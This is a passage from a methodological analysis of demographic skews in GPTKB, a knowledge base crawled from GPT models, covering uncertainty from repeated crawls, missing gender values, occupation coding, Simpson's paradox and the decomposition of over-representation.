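The usual margin of error for a share is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). With 1,236,491 nationality triples, this gives ±0.08 percentage points for the American share and ±0.02 for the Chinese share. Kronk reports a similarly small margin for women in Wikidata, ±0.04 points.

These margins are correct for a random sample, but the knowledge base is a complete count of what one crawl produced, so it has no sampling error. The uncertainty that matters is how much the share would change if someone repeated the crawl, reworded the prompt, cleaned the values by different rules or used another model.

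Differences in data cleaning can easily outweigh the sampling error. Suppose that 2 of the 31.5 percentage points for Americans come from entries with the value "United_States". An analyst who failed to merge those entries with the other American ones would report 29.5%, a change more than 20 times the margin of error. Hu and colleagues found 88 labels for the United Kingdom alone in version 2.0, so a text search for one label could miss many people. Published counts of the people in version 1.5 also differ. Hu and colleagues, who built it, count 1,077,803 entities in the class "person" and 138,646 in "human", which is about 16,000 more in total than Ghosh and colleagues found in the same knowledge base. Neither group explains the difference.

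Answers about a single entity also varied widely across the repeated Babylon crawls. Giordano and Razniewski got between 14 and 40 triples for King Hammurabi, and only two of the ten identical runs had any triples for the Celestial Bull. If answers about a footballer varied this much, the footballer's nationality would appear in some runs and not in others, changing both the country's count and the total it is divided by.

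Giordano and Razniewski leave testing different wordings of the prompt for future work. A later section covers whether the prompt's language changes the country a model assumes by default.

### An interval from repeated crawls

Repeated crawls, each cleaned by the same rules, give a more useful margin. Suppose that ten of them produce these American shares:

30.1%, 32.4%, 29.5%, 33.0%, 31.2%, 30.6%, 32.1%, 28.9%, 31.8%, 30.4%

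The mean is 31.0%, and the standard deviation *s* is 1.33 points. With *R* runs, the range in which one further crawl should fall 95% of the time is:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/R)

For ten runs, *t* is 2.26, so the range is 31.0 ± 3.1, or 27.9% to 34.1%. This range is appropriate for judging a single published crawl such as version 1.5. The average over many crawls has a narrower interval, *t* × *s* / √*R*, which is ±0.9 here.

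In this invented case, the uncertainty is almost 40 times the sampling margin, yet the conclusion about Americans would hardly change. Their share of the nationalities would still be between 6.5 and 7.9 times their share of the world's population. The conclusion about Russians is less secure. They have 1.4% of the nationalities and 1.8% of the population, a ratio of 0.78. A rerun, or a decision to count "Soviet" as Russian, could raise their share of the nationalities by a few tenths of a percentage point and make them over-represented instead of under-represented.

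To measure the effect of the prompt's wording, one could write five versions with the same meaning and run each three times. The variation within each version measures chance, and the variation between versions measures wording. The five versions are not a random sample of all possible prompts, so it is better to publish their averages separately than to combine them into one interval. Results from different models should also be reported separately. A difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 limits how far the GPT-4.1 figure can be generalized to other language models, but doesn't make that figure wrong.

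Ten repeats of version 1.5 would cost about $141,000 and take 180 days if run one after another. Small crawls are affordable, but their shares will probably vary more than those of a full crawl, which makes the interval too wide. They also inflate the total variation distance, which sums absolute differences, so chance differences cannot cancel out. A small crawl will therefore appear to differ from the baseline even if the model has no skew.

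An easier approximation is possible with version 1.5, because Hu and colleagues recorded which entity led to each new one. An analyst could group people by their ancestor in, say, the third layer of the crawl, draw whole groups at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, and recalculate the share. Repeating this 1,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives an interval.

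This method, called a cluster bootstrap, accounts for a crawl gaining or losing people in batches. If people came in batches of 50 with a correlation of 0.3 in whether they are American, the margin would be √(1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 4, times the simple one, which is roughly ±0.3 points. The method may exaggerate the dependence, since a person whose recorded ancestor disappeared might still enter through another link. Because it reuses the answers from one crawl, it cannot measure how much the model's answers would change in another crawl.

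## Gender: stated values, missing values and reversed results

The gender balance in GPTKB reverses between versions. In version 1, Hu and colleagues counted about 15,000 female values and 8,000 male ones. For version 1.5, *Mining the Mind* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports 196,326 female and 168,835 male values, a female-to-male ratio of 1.16. Both results are the opposite of what one would expect from Wikidata and Wikipedia. In version 2.0, however, Hu and colleagues report 34,000 women and 70,000 men, a ratio of 0.49.

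The overall ratio of female to male values in version 1.5 is 1.16, but it also varies widely between classes. It is 1.31 for the class "person" and 0.88 for the smaller class "human", though both consist of people. For fictional characters, it is 0.69 (22,947 female values and 33,330 male ones).

Data cleaning has only a small effect on this result. The count for version 1.5 leaves out 6,388 values spelled "Male" with a capital letter. Including them, and however many are spelled "Female", would lower the overall ratio to between 1.12 and 1.15.

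### Most people have no stated gender

The version 1 entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham gives his birthplace, three occupations, a number of children and an invented wife, but not his gender. In version 1.5, only 270,694 of the 1,200,692 people (about 22.5%) have a gender value.

The stating rate is even lower in version 1, at 8% or less, with only 23,000 gender values for about 281,000 people. In version 2.0 it could be as high as 63%, based on 104,000 gender values and the 166,328 entities that Hu and colleagues count in the class "human". However, some of those values probably belong to fictional characters. In version 1.5, people account for 74% of the female and male values. If the proportion were the same in version 2.0, the stating rate would be about 46%.

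Excluding the fictional characters from version 2.0 may be difficult. One of its largest classes, with more than 25,000 members, is "fictional beaver". Presumably the program merged many other fictional characters into that class by mistake.

With so many values missing, the stated ones say little about the share of women among all the people. That share is lowest if everyone without a value is a man, and highest if everyone without a value is a woman:

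lowest share = c × p

highest share = c × p + (1 − c)

Here *c* is the stating rate and *p* is the female share of the stated values. For the class "person" in version 1.5, *c* is 21.7% and *p* is 56.8%, so women make up between 12% and 91% of the class. A larger knowledge base with the same stating rate would not narrow this range.

The same calculation gives 5% to 97% for version 1 and 20% to 58% for version 2.0. The version 2.0 range is wider if some of the values belong to fictional characters. All three ranges include 29%, the share of women in Wikidata, so the reversal is compatible with no change in the share of women.

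It also means that ChatGPT may have been right after all when it said it knew more males than females.

### How unequal the stating rates would have to be

A mostly male group can produce mostly female values if the model states women's gender more often than men's. If there are *F* women and *M* men, with stating rates *s*₁ for women and *s*₂ for men, then:

stated ratio = (F × s₁) / (M × s₂) = true ratio × (s₁ / s₂)

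The class "person" in version 1.5 has 1,061,852 members, with 130,937 female and 99,617 male values. This table shows the stating rates that would produce those values under three assumptions about the true ratio:

| Assumed true ratio | Women's stating rate | Men's stating rate | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, as in English Wikipedia | 74% | 11% | 6.6 |
| 0.4, as in Wikidata | 43% | 13% | 3.3 |
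| 1, equal numbers | 25% | 19% | 1.3 |

Every row is arithmetically possible. The first row requires a very large difference between women and men, but the second seems quite believable for a model that omits gender most of the time.

Ghosh and colleagues compare the 1.16 directly with the 0.2 from English Wikipedia, but the two figures differ greatly in coverage. Yunus and colleagues dropped only 47,838 biographies for lack of a gender, about 6% of those left after removing duplicates, whereas version 1.5 has no gender for 78% of its people.

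### An estimate from first names

Hu and colleagues ran the first names of people without a gender value in version 1 through gender-guesser, a Python library that looks names up in a list. It classified 47% as male and 37% as female, or 0.79 women per man. The stated values cover 15,000 women and 8,000 men, or 1.88 women per man. The model therefore seems to have stated women's gender about 2.4 times as often as men's (1.88 / 0.79).

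The estimate of 2.4 assumes that the unclassified 16% of names divide between women and men in the same way as the others. It would be 3.2 if they all belonged to men and 1.7 if they all belonged to women. The stating rates would be equal only if women made up 65% of the people, which would require all of the unclassified people and about a quarter of those with male-looking names to be women. So GPT-4o-mini very likely stated women's gender more often than men's, even if the estimate is rough.

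A recount could check two other assumptions. Hu and colleagues do not say whether the percentages refer to people or to distinct names, and a list of distinct names would count all the people named John as one entry. The gender values may also include fictional characters whose names were not part of the comparison.

Names indicate gender less reliably across cultures. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, and Jean is a man's name in France but often a woman's in Britain. Chinese and Hungarian names traditionally put the family name first, so a program that looks up the first word of "Mao Zedong" is looking up a surname. Many Chinese given names also become ambiguous in Latin letters, because characters that suggest different genders can have the same spelling. Even within one language, usage changes over time. Evelyn is now usually a woman's name, but the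 novelist Evelyn Waugh was a man. Pen names can also mislead, as with George Eliot, who was a woman.

These errors may not matter much for the overall ratio in version 1, where Americans and British people are by far the largest groups. They would matter a lot in a comparison of Chinese and American women. That comparison would require checking a sample of names from each country by hand and correcting each country's share separately, using the method for wrong labels described earlier.

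Invented people can also distort gender counts based on first names. *Introducing GPTKB to the Semantic Web*, a later paper by Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, estimates that more than 60% of the triples in version 1 are hallucinations. An invented person has a first name but no true gender. If the model invents women and men in equal numbers, a count by first name will show a more even balance than exists among the real people the model has facts about.

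Inferring gender from names removes only part of the difference from Wikidata. The stated ratio in version 1 is 4.7 times Wikidata's 0.40. Unequal stating rates account for a factor of 2.4, and the remaining factor of about 2 arises because the names are more balanced than the people in Wikidata. That balance could come from invented people, misclassified names, a higher proportion of entertainers or recent people, or deliberate changes to the model.

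### Deliberate debiasing or selective mention

Hu and colleagues favour the last of these explanations. They suggest that the version 1 figures reflect efforts to remove gender bias from the model, and for version 1.5 they infer "active debiasing" by the provider from the two totals alone. Ghosh and colleagues also write of "active gender debiasing", meaning that OpenAI deliberately trained the model to counter a skew towards men. This is a reasonable guess, since companies do try to reduce such skews, but none of the three papers tests it.

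Ghosh and colleagues also give the main reason to doubt that most people in the knowledge base are women. They observe that GPT-4.1 gives a person's gender only when it is relevant to the context, and they found the same pattern for other personal attributes. The most frequent value for race or ethnicity is "African-American", which appears almost exclusively for notable activists, jazz musicians, victims of hate crimes, and politicians of the Reconstruction and civil rights eras. Religion appears mainly for clergy and other religious leaders, and disability for people such as Paralympic athletes. Inferring from the stated genders that most people are women is therefore as unreliable as inferring from the stated ethnicities that most are African-American.

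This selective mention is an example of reporting bias, which *Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them* (2024) defines as a mismatch between how often something appears in a dataset and how often it occurs in reality. It often arises because people write down what is unusual and leave out what is ordinary. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme and to the philosopher Paul Grice's work on cooperation in conversation. Speakers can leave unsaid most of the knowledge about the world that they share with their listeners. A journalist may therefore write "female surgeon" but is unlikely to write "male surgeon".

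Anyone who learns only from language will inherit these gaps. *Event knowledge in large language models* cites research showing that blind people's beliefs about animal colours match the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

A language model should be able to learn most people's gender from pronouns, so the gap probably comes from what the model includes in an open-ended list rather than from what it could answer if asked directly. If biographies draw attention to gender mainly when the subject is a woman, as in "the first woman to win the prize", a gender triple becomes more likely after a woman's name. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the GPTKB models.

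Sexual orientation in Wikidata is a more extreme case. Three quarters of the recorded values are not heterosexual, compared with about 12% in the survey that Kronk used as a baseline. If the survey figure applied to everyone in Wikidata, the formula for stating rates would mean that editors record orientation about 23 times as often for people who are not heterosexual as for people who are. Kronk also counted everyone without a value as heterosexual, and the share who are not heterosexual then fell below 0.2%. The share is therefore far above or far below the survey figure, depending on how one treats the missing values.

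Debiasing and selective mention lead to different predictions. If debiasing made the model name more women, women should still be close to half or more of the people once everyone's gender is known, and the ratio should not depend on the stating rate. Under selective mention, most of the people without a value should be men, and the female majority should shrink as the stating rate rises. The published counts fit the second pattern:

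| Group | Stating rate | Female-to-male ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, people | up to 8% | 1.88 |
| Version 1.5, class "person" | 22% | 1.31 |
| Version 1.5, class "human" | 28% | 0.88 |
| Version 1.5, fictional characters | 60% | 0.69 |
| Version 2.0, class "human" | up to 63% | 0.49 |

Five groups from three models are not strong evidence, though the order is striking. Writers choose the gender of fictional characters, so there is no reason to expect the characters' true gender ratio to match that of real people. The classes "human" and "person" may also contain different people. "Human" is Wikidata's own term, so the model may use it when its answer follows the format of a Wikidata record, which usually includes gender.

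In version 1.5, the class "saint" has 1,056 female gender values and 453 male ones, although most recognised saints are men. Debiasing could explain this only if the model had named an enormous number of obscure female saints. More likely, the model left out the gender of most of the men.

The two explanations could both be true. If a company trained a model not to mention gender unnecessarily, the remaining mentions would be the ones where gender seems noteworthy, which are more often about women. An attempt to reduce bias would then have produced the female majority without adding any women. A later section covers experiments that compare models before and after post-training. For now, selective mention is the better-supported explanation of the female majority, and debiasing may account for some of the remaining difference from Wikidata.

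### Why version 2.0 does not settle the question

Taken at face value, the fall from 1.16 to 0.49 suggests that OpenAI debiased GPT-4.1 more heavily than GPT-5.1. But several other things changed along with the model:

- The average list of facts is more than twice as long, and a longer list is more likely to include gender for everyone.
- Words such as "noblewoman" or "statesman" in the descriptions added to the prompt already reveal the gender, which could encourage the model to list it or make it seem redundant.
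- Version 2.0 has about a seventh as many people. They may be more prominent on average, and the most prominent historical figures are mostly men.
- Version 1.5 could count a woman twice if she appeared under both her maiden and married names, which is less likely in version 2.0.
- The new filter for English names in Latin script may change the mix of countries.

The published versions also differ in how they merge facts. According to GPTKB's notes on an early export of version 2.0, five differently worded facts about Vannevar Bush became a single triple. Version 1.5 does not merge facts in this way during the crawl. This difference probably has little effect on the gender ratio, but it is another reason not to compare the raw totals.

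The change in stating rates could explain the reversal on its own. If the true ratio of women to men was 0.4 in both versions, GPT-4.1 stated gender 3.3 times as often for women as for men in the class "person", while GPT-5.1 did so only 1.2 times as often. GPT-5.1's stating rates would be roughly 72% for women and 59% for men if all the values belong to the class "human".

Running both prompts on both models for the same 1,000 people could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt. If the ratio changed mainly with the prompt, debiasing would be a poor explanation for the reversal. At the prices Hu and colleagues paid for version 2.0, 1,000 requests to GPT-5.1 cost about $4.

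### Better ways to count women and men

The easiest improvement is to recount the existing data. GPTKB's download page offers every major version, including all 38,450,135 facts in version 2.0. One could group the people in version 1.5 by how many triples they have, then calculate how often gender is stated and the gender ratio in each group. If the female majority shrinks steadily as the number of triples rises, that would support selective mention, since the model and prompt are the same for every group. People with more triples also tend to be more famous, so the comparison should control for birth year and occupation.

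A recount cannot recover the missing values, but one can draw a random sample of people from the knowledge base and prompt the same model for each person's gender. The prompt should include a few identifying facts, such as birth year and occupation, to distinguish people who share a name, such as John Martin, and should allow the answer "unknown". With 2,000 people and a female share of about 30%, the margin of error would be 2 percentage points, far narrower than the range of 12% to 91%.

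The sample would also give the two stating rates directly. Suppose the follow-up answers identify 600 women and 1,400 men, of whom 258 women and 185 men already had a gender triple. The stating rates are then 43% for women and 13% for men. One could repeat this for each nationality, since the difference between the two rates may vary by country.

When asked directly, the model might guess a person's gender from their first name. Checking a few hundred answers against reliable biographies would show how often this goes wrong. New questions are also possible only while the model is available, and Hu and colleagues warn that companies can withdraw closed models.

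Another option is to have the model write a short biography of each person and count the pronouns. English makes it awkward to write several sentences about someone without "he" or "she", so gender appears even when the writer has no reason to mention it. The LLMpedia crawls have already produced suitable articles for three other models. The count must include only pronouns that refer to the subject, because an article about a male politician may contain many that refer to his wife. "They" also needs care, because a model may use it for a non-binary person, for a group, or for someone whose gender it cannot determine.

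The one-sentence descriptions in version 2.0 would be less useful for identifying gender, because many contain no pronoun. But they exist even for the roughly 590,000 entities about which the crawl never asked the model for facts, and words like "actress" or "king" would identify some of the women and men among those entities.

To get a person's gender from a source outside the model, one can match the person to a Wikidata record by name and birth date. About 80% of these records include a gender, but only 43% of entities in version 1.5 are in Wikidata. Matched people will resemble the people in Wikidata, and unmatched people are more likely to be obscure or invented. The matches are therefore useful for checking the model's answers, but would give a poor estimate of the share of women in the whole knowledge base.

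Using two of these methods on the same sample would be better than relying on one. If, for example, the follow-up question and the pronouns give different genders for 5% of the people, researchers could check those entries by hand.

### Non-binary and transgender people

Ghosh and colleagues found 589 values of "non-binary" and 413 of "transgender woman" in version 1.5, together about 0.27% of the gender values. Kronk puts the share of people listed as non-binary or trans in Wikidata at 0.02%, so GPT-4.1 appears to list people this way more than ten times as often.

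The stating rate also affects this comparison. A text about a non-binary person is especially likely to mention gender, so the model may well state it for nearly all non-binary people while omitting it for most others. As a share of all people, with or without a gender value, non-binary people make up at most 0.08% in version 1.5 and about 0.016% in Wikidata. That difference is roughly fivefold, and it would be smaller if some of the 1,002 values belong to fictional characters.

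The 413 may undercount transgender women, because the model may list others simply as "female". Wikidata has separate values for trans women and trans men, so someone it lists as a trans woman could count as a woman in GPTKB. Ghosh and colleagues do not give a figure for trans men. Yunus and colleagues found that trans women were the largest group in English Wikipedia after men and women, with 225 articles.

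Because these counts are so small, even rare mistakes can inflate them considerably. If the model wrongly gave one of these two values to 1 in 1,000 of the entities now listed as female or male, it would create about 365 false entries, more than a third of the current total for the two values. Values that look like rare genders can also be data errors. Yunus and colleagues removed 28 of their initial 52 gender values because they were dead links.

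Most methods for counting women and men work badly for transgender and nonbinary people. Name lists have only male and female categories, which is why Yunus and colleagues decided not to fill in missing genders from names. Pronouns don't distinguish trans women from other women, because most texts refer to trans women as "she" too. Prompting a model to guess whether a living person is transgender could also produce a false claim about that person or disclose something private.

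It is safer to work only with the values already in the knowledge base. There are few enough that a reviewer can read each one, remove duplicates and fictional characters, and compare the rest with what the people have said publicly about themselves. The result is best published as a count with its error rate, because a percentage would suggest that everyone without a gender value is a woman or a man.

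## Occupation, alone and combined with gender and nationality

Among people with a stated gender in GPTKB v1.5, the ratio of women to men is 39.5 for nurses and 0.03 for actors. The nurse ratio reflects a real tendency in GPT-4.1's answers, but the actor ratio is low because most women who act are labeled "actress" instead. Telling such cases apart requires checking the job labels.

### People with several jobs

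Ronald Reagan was a film actor before he went into politics. A labour survey normally records a person's main current job, so in 1985 he would have counted only as a politician, but a knowledge base may list both occupations. The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) allows either approach. It defines an occupation as a set of jobs with very similar tasks, and a person can belong to one through a main job, a second job or an earlier job.

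To find the share of women among actors, one should count Reagan as a full actor. Counting him among the politicians too does not distort that share. In a breakdown of everyone by occupation, he can count as half an actor and half a politician, just as someone with two nationalities can count half toward each.

Hu and colleagues count about 281,000 members of the class "person" in version 1 but only 191,000 occupation triples, so at least 32% of these people have no occupation listed.

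Like nationalities, occupations can appear as plain text or as links to entities. In version 1.5, about 816,000 of the occupation triples end in plain text, some of it over 100 characters long. The labels range from broad ones like "athlete" to narrow ones like "rugby union player". *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, gives this uneven detail as one reason occupational gaps are hard to measure.

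### Mapping labels to a standard classification

The usual standard is the ILO's International Standard Classification of Occupations, or ISCO. Its codes have up to four digits, and each digit adds detail. Actors have the code 2655, which places them among professionals (2), then legal, social and cultural professionals (26), then creative and performing artists (265).

Mapping only the most common occupation labels by hand can cover most of the people in a dataset. *Wikigender* (2022) found 5,891 different occupations in English Wikipedia biographies, but the top 100 covered 78.6% of the biographies.

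For rarer labels, one can look for a match in ESCO, the European Commission's catalogue of occupations. Version 1.2.0 contains 3,039 occupations (ESCO, 2025), and according to ESCO's *International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO)*, each has exactly one ISCO code.

Vague labels are harder to code because every ESCO occupation is at least as specific as a four-digit ISCO group. "Educator" could mean anyone from a nursery teacher to a professor. A "nurse" could belong to group 222 or 322, depending on skill level, and a "painter" could be an artist (2651) or a decorator (713). Saints and activists have no obvious code and need their own categories.

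A language model can code the remaining labels, but not reliably at four digits. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 36,062 real job descriptions, and it chose the right four-digit code for 42.6%. Human coders agree with each other only 51% to 56% of the time. Broad categories seem much easier. *Digital Transformation and the Restructuring of Employment* (2025) used a language model and fixed rules to sort job titles from Chinese companies into a few functional groups, and 492 of 500 checked titles were sorted correctly. Part of the difference may be that the titles were clearer than the job descriptions.

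One-digit occupation codes are too broad for studying gender, because they group nurses, software developers and actors together as "professionals". Two-digit codes separate them and are a reasonable default. For the few occupations that matter most to an analysis, checking every label by hand is better.

Comparisons with national statistics need another mapping, because many countries have their own job categories. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) matched 40 everyday job names to US labour statistics by hand. The statistics had no entry for "sheriff", so the paper used the entries for police officers and their supervisors instead.

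### The leading occupations by nationality

Ghosh and colleagues list the most frequent occupations in version 1.5 for 17 nationalities, including these eight:

| Nationality | Most frequent occupations |
|---|---|
| American | author, politician, actor, actress, musician |
| British | footballer, cricketer, politician, priest, rugby union player |
| Canadian | politician, ice hockey player, actor, actress, musician |
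| German | footballer, politician, professor, writer, composer |
| Indian | politician, actor, actress, film director, writer |
| Japanese | footballer, voice actor, actor, singer, actress |
| Nigerian | politician, songwriter, singer, footballer, musician |
| Ethiopian | athlete |

"Politician" comes first for nine of the 17 nationalities and "footballer" for six. The exceptions are Americans and Ethiopians. Footballers probably rank high because encyclopedias have many articles about them. Sport is also the most common field in the biographies that *Wikigender* examined.

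The rankings depend heavily on how finely the labels divide each field. "Actor" and "actress" take up two of the five places for ten nationalities, and merging them could well put acting first in India. In the Nigerian list, songwriters, singers and musicians all belong to ISCO group 2652, so music may be more common than politics. "Footballer", by contrast, may be too broad, because in Australia it can mean a player of any of several sports.

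### Actors and politicians

The ratio of 0.03 for actors means that women are about 3% of the people who have both the label "actor" and a stated gender. It does not measure how many women in the knowledge base act for a living. If 10,000 men and 300 women had the label "actor", and another 9,000 women had the label "actress", the ratio for "actor" would be 0.03, but the ratio for both labels combined would be 9,300 / 10,000, or 0.93.

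Recounting the real data would mean combining the labels "actor" and "actress", counting anyone who has both only once, and treating every "actress" as a woman even if her entry has no gender value. People labelled "actor" without a gender would still need one of the follow-up methods described earlier. The same applies to pairs like "businessman" and "businesswoman".

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the lean towards women in some occupations to active debiasing, and give "actress" as an example. But "actress" would refer only to women in any English text, so it is not evidence of debiasing.

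The ratio of 3.12 for politicians is more surprising, since 76% of those with a stated gender are women. Here too, the likely cause is that the model's output includes gender more often for women than for men. If it included gender for half of 2,000 female politicians and 4% of 8,000 male ones, the ratio would be 3.1. A gap that wide is plausible in politics, where many women were the first women to hold their office.

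Among footballers whose gender is stated, the ratio of women to men is 0.31, so 24% are women. The true share would be closer to 9% if GPT-4.1 includes gender 3.3 times as often for women as for men. That is the factor that would make the ratio for the class "person" match Wikidata's.

### Nurses and software engineers

A female-to-male ratio of *r* corresponds to a female share of *r* / (1 + *r*), so the ratio of 39.5 for nurses means 97.5% are women, and the ratio of 0.38 for software engineers means 28% are women. Ghosh and colleagues base these ratios on 1,541 triples for nurses and 696 for software engineers. If each triple represents a person with a stated gender, there are about 1,503 female and 38 male nurses, and about 192 female and 504 male software engineers.

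This table compares the shares of women with labour statistics from *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) and with the people in Wikidata, as counted by Kronk:

| Occupation | Version 1.5, stated values | Version 1.5, corrected by the factor of 3.3 | Labour statistics | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 97.5% | 92% | 88.1% | 81.4% |
| Software engineer | 28% | 10% | 21.5% (developers) | 14.8% (computer scientists) |

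By the stated values, women make up a larger share of both nurses and software engineers in the knowledge base than in either baseline. After the correction, this is still true of nurses, but the share of women among software engineers is lower than in the baselines. The shares alone therefore don't show whether the model exaggerates the number of men in software.

If the model's output includes gender more often for women than for men, by the same factor in both occupations, an odds ratio cancels out that factor. The odds ratio is the female-to-male ratio for nurses divided by the one for software engineers. It is 39.5 / 0.38, or about 104, in the knowledge base, compared with 27 in the labour statistics and 25 in Wikidata. Gender therefore separates the two occupations about four times as strongly in the knowledge base as in either baseline.

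This is the best evidence of association bias in the published GPTKB results. It rests on only 38 male nurses, but the odds ratio should still be between about 72 and 149. Fame is unlikely to explain it, because the nurses in Wikidata are notable too. If the model mentioned gender mainly when it was unusual for the job, male nurses and female engineers would be over-represented among the stated values, making the odds ratio smaller.

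Two occupations are not enough to show a general pattern, and "computer scientist" is an imperfect match for "software engineer". Repeating the calculation for 50 occupations would show whether the model usually exaggerates the differences between them.

### When the total points the wrong way

Differences in occupation can also distort comparisons between nationalities. In this invented knowledge base, each cell gives the number of women out of all people in the group:

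| | Brazilians | Norwegians |
|---|---|---|
| Footballers | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Singers | 120 of 200 (60%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Total | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 410 of 1,000 (41%) |

Among both footballers and singers, the share of women is higher for Brazilians than for Norwegians, but overall it is twice as high for Norwegians. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when groups are combined. It happens here because most of the Brazilians are footballers and most of the Norwegians are singers, who are more often women.

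Standardisation removes this effect by giving both nationalities the same mix of occupations:

standardised share = m₁ × f₁ + m₂ × f₂ + …

Here *m* is an occupation's share of the common mix and *f* is the share of women in that occupation. With a common mix of half footballers and half singers, the result is 35% for Brazilians and 27.5% for Norwegians. Wikidata's mix is a sensible choice for both sides when comparing a knowledge base with Wikidata. If one group is ahead in some occupations and behind in others, the choice of mix can determine which group has the higher result, so more than one mix is worth trying.

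The formula must use shares because averaging the female-to-male ratios of separate groups does not give the ratio for the groups combined. The ratios for nurses and software engineers in version 1.5 average 19.9, but the two groups together have about 1,695 women and 542 men, a ratio of 3.1.

Nobody has published a standardised gender ratio for any version of GPTKB. For version 2.0, Hu and colleagues give only the total numbers of male and female values, but their public query service would let anyone break these down by occupation.

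Research on other sources shows that breaking occupations down by gender and other attributes together can reveal patterns that a count by gender alone would miss. *Diversity matters* (2023) found that the occupations in Wikidata that lean towards men vary widely between countries, while those that lean towards women are mostly of a few similar types. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) asked an early language model, GPT-2, to complete sentences about people's jobs. The most common job for men was security guard, but this was not the most common job for Buddhist, Christian, Jewish or liberal men.

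Kronk gives a representation ratio of 0.11 for women from outside Western Europe and North America, compared with 0.57 for all women. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. People from outside the West account for about 47% of the citizenship statements and 86% of the world's population, so a ratio of 0.11 would mean that only about 10% of the non-Westerners in the knowledge base are women. For women to make up 28.7% overall, about 45% of the Westerners would then have to be women, yet Kronk reports only 29.7% among English speakers and 18.1% among German speakers.

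### Small groups

Dividing people by gender, occupation and nationality produces very small groups. Chinese people make up 1% of all nationalities in version 1.5. If the same share holds among the 696 software engineers, only about seven are Chinese. If two of those seven were women, the share of women would be 29%, but one more or one fewer would change it to 43% or 14%.

The Wilson interval, a version of which Kronk uses, gives a sensible margin for such groups:

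(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the size of the group, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For two women out of seven, the interval runs from 8% to 64%. A knowledge base is not a random sample, so the interval is only a rough guide to how much such a small count could vary by chance.

Small groups also explain why some occupations have only one gender. Ghosh and colleagues found 189 occupations with no women and 203 with no men. The occupations with no women average only 19 triples each, and the Wilson interval for zero women out of 19 reaches 17%. Even if women made up 10% of an occupation, a sample of 19 people would have a 14% chance of including none. With hundreds of rare job labels, many will have no women by chance alone.

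The occupations with no men average 96 triples, so chance is less likely to explain the absence of men. However, the group includes "actress", and one very common label can raise the average considerably. Both lists also contain misclassified values such as "casino" and leave out everyone without a stated gender. The larger number of all-female occupations is therefore weak evidence of a preference for women.

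The simplest remedy for small groups is to merge them, for example by using two-digit ISCO codes or combining neighbouring countries. Another is partial pooling, which moves each group's share towards the overall share:

pooled share = (x + k × P) / (n + k)

Here *x* is the number of women in the group, *P* is the overall share, and *k* sets how much weight the overall share gets. With *k* = 20, a group of five Finnish software engineers with no women would get (0 + 20 × 0.28) / 25, or 22%, instead of 0%. The estimate for a group of 500 would hardly change. Pooling can hide a genuinely unusual group, so the raw counts belong in the results as well.

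Even good intervals will produce false alarms if there are enough groups. Fifty occupations and 50 nationalities make 2,500 combinations, and about 125 of them would fall outside a 95% interval by chance.

### Do female majorities cluster in English-speaking countries?

Ghosh and colleagues also compared gender ratios across the 50 most frequent nationalities. Of the nationalities with more female than male values, 43% belong to English-speaking countries, which they take as a sign of "selective gender debiasing".

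The 43% means little unless we know how many of all 50 nationalities are English-speaking, which the paper does not report. Suppose that 21 of the 50 have a female majority and that 9 of those 21 (43%) are English-speaking. If there are 10 English-speaking nationalities, then 9 of the 10 (90%) have a female majority, compared with 12 of the other 40 (30%). But if the definition includes countries like India and Nigeria, where English is an official language, there might be 20. Then 9 of the 20 (45%) have a female majority, compared with 12 of the other 30 (40%).

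Ghosh and colleagues also conclude that the bias "flips" for non-English-speaking countries. This cannot be true of all these countries, since they account for the other 57% of the nationalities with a female majority.

Any real difference may have causes other than debiasing. Actress is among the leading occupations for Americans, Canadians and Australians but not for Germans, Italians or Russians, so the mix of occupations could explain part of the difference. The model's output may also include women's gender more often for some nationalities than for others. Part of the difference may already exist among recorded people, as Kronk's figures for English and German speakers suggest, though the shares for Spanish and Polish speakers are almost as high as for English speakers.

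A fair test would standardise each nationality's ratio to a common mix of occupations and divide it by the same country's ratio in Wikidata. If the English-speaking countries still stood out, debiasing that worked mainly in English would become a more plausible explanation.

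## Comparing a model's facts with its training text

Wikidata accounts for only part of the American lead in GPTKB v1.5. The rest arose somewhere between the written record and the finished knowledge base, and the training text is the obvious candidate. Ghosh and colleagues say the lead of English-speaking countries reflects this text, but they could not check because OpenAI does not publish it. Testing the explanation would require counting the people in the text as well as those in the knowledge base.

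### From the world to the knowledge base

A person has to get through six stages before a nationality query counts them:

1. Someone writes about them, for example in a newspaper or an encyclopedia.
2. The developer includes some of that writing in the training text.
3. The model retains facts about them.
4. Post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, does not stop the model from stating those facts.
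5. The crawl reaches them, and the model's answer includes a nationality.
6. Consolidation keeps their entry separate from other people's.

A group's share can change at every stage. Taking the logarithm of the representation ratio splits the total change into parts that add up:

log(KB / population) = log(recorded people / population) + log(training text / recorded people) + log(KB / training text)

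Each name stands for the group's share of that set, and KB is the knowledge base. The equation always holds, because multiplying the three ratios cancels the two middle shares. This table applies it to Americans in version 1.5, with Wikidata as the record. The 25% for the training text is invented, since nobody outside OpenAI knows the real figure:

| Part | Shares | Ratio | Log ratio (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
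| Recorded people over population | 9.5% / 4.3% | 2.2 | +1.14 |
| Training text over recorded people | 25% / 9.5% | 2.6 | +1.40 |
| KB over training text | 31.5% / 25% | 1.3 | +0.33 |
| Total | 31.5% / 4.3% | 7.3 | +2.87 |

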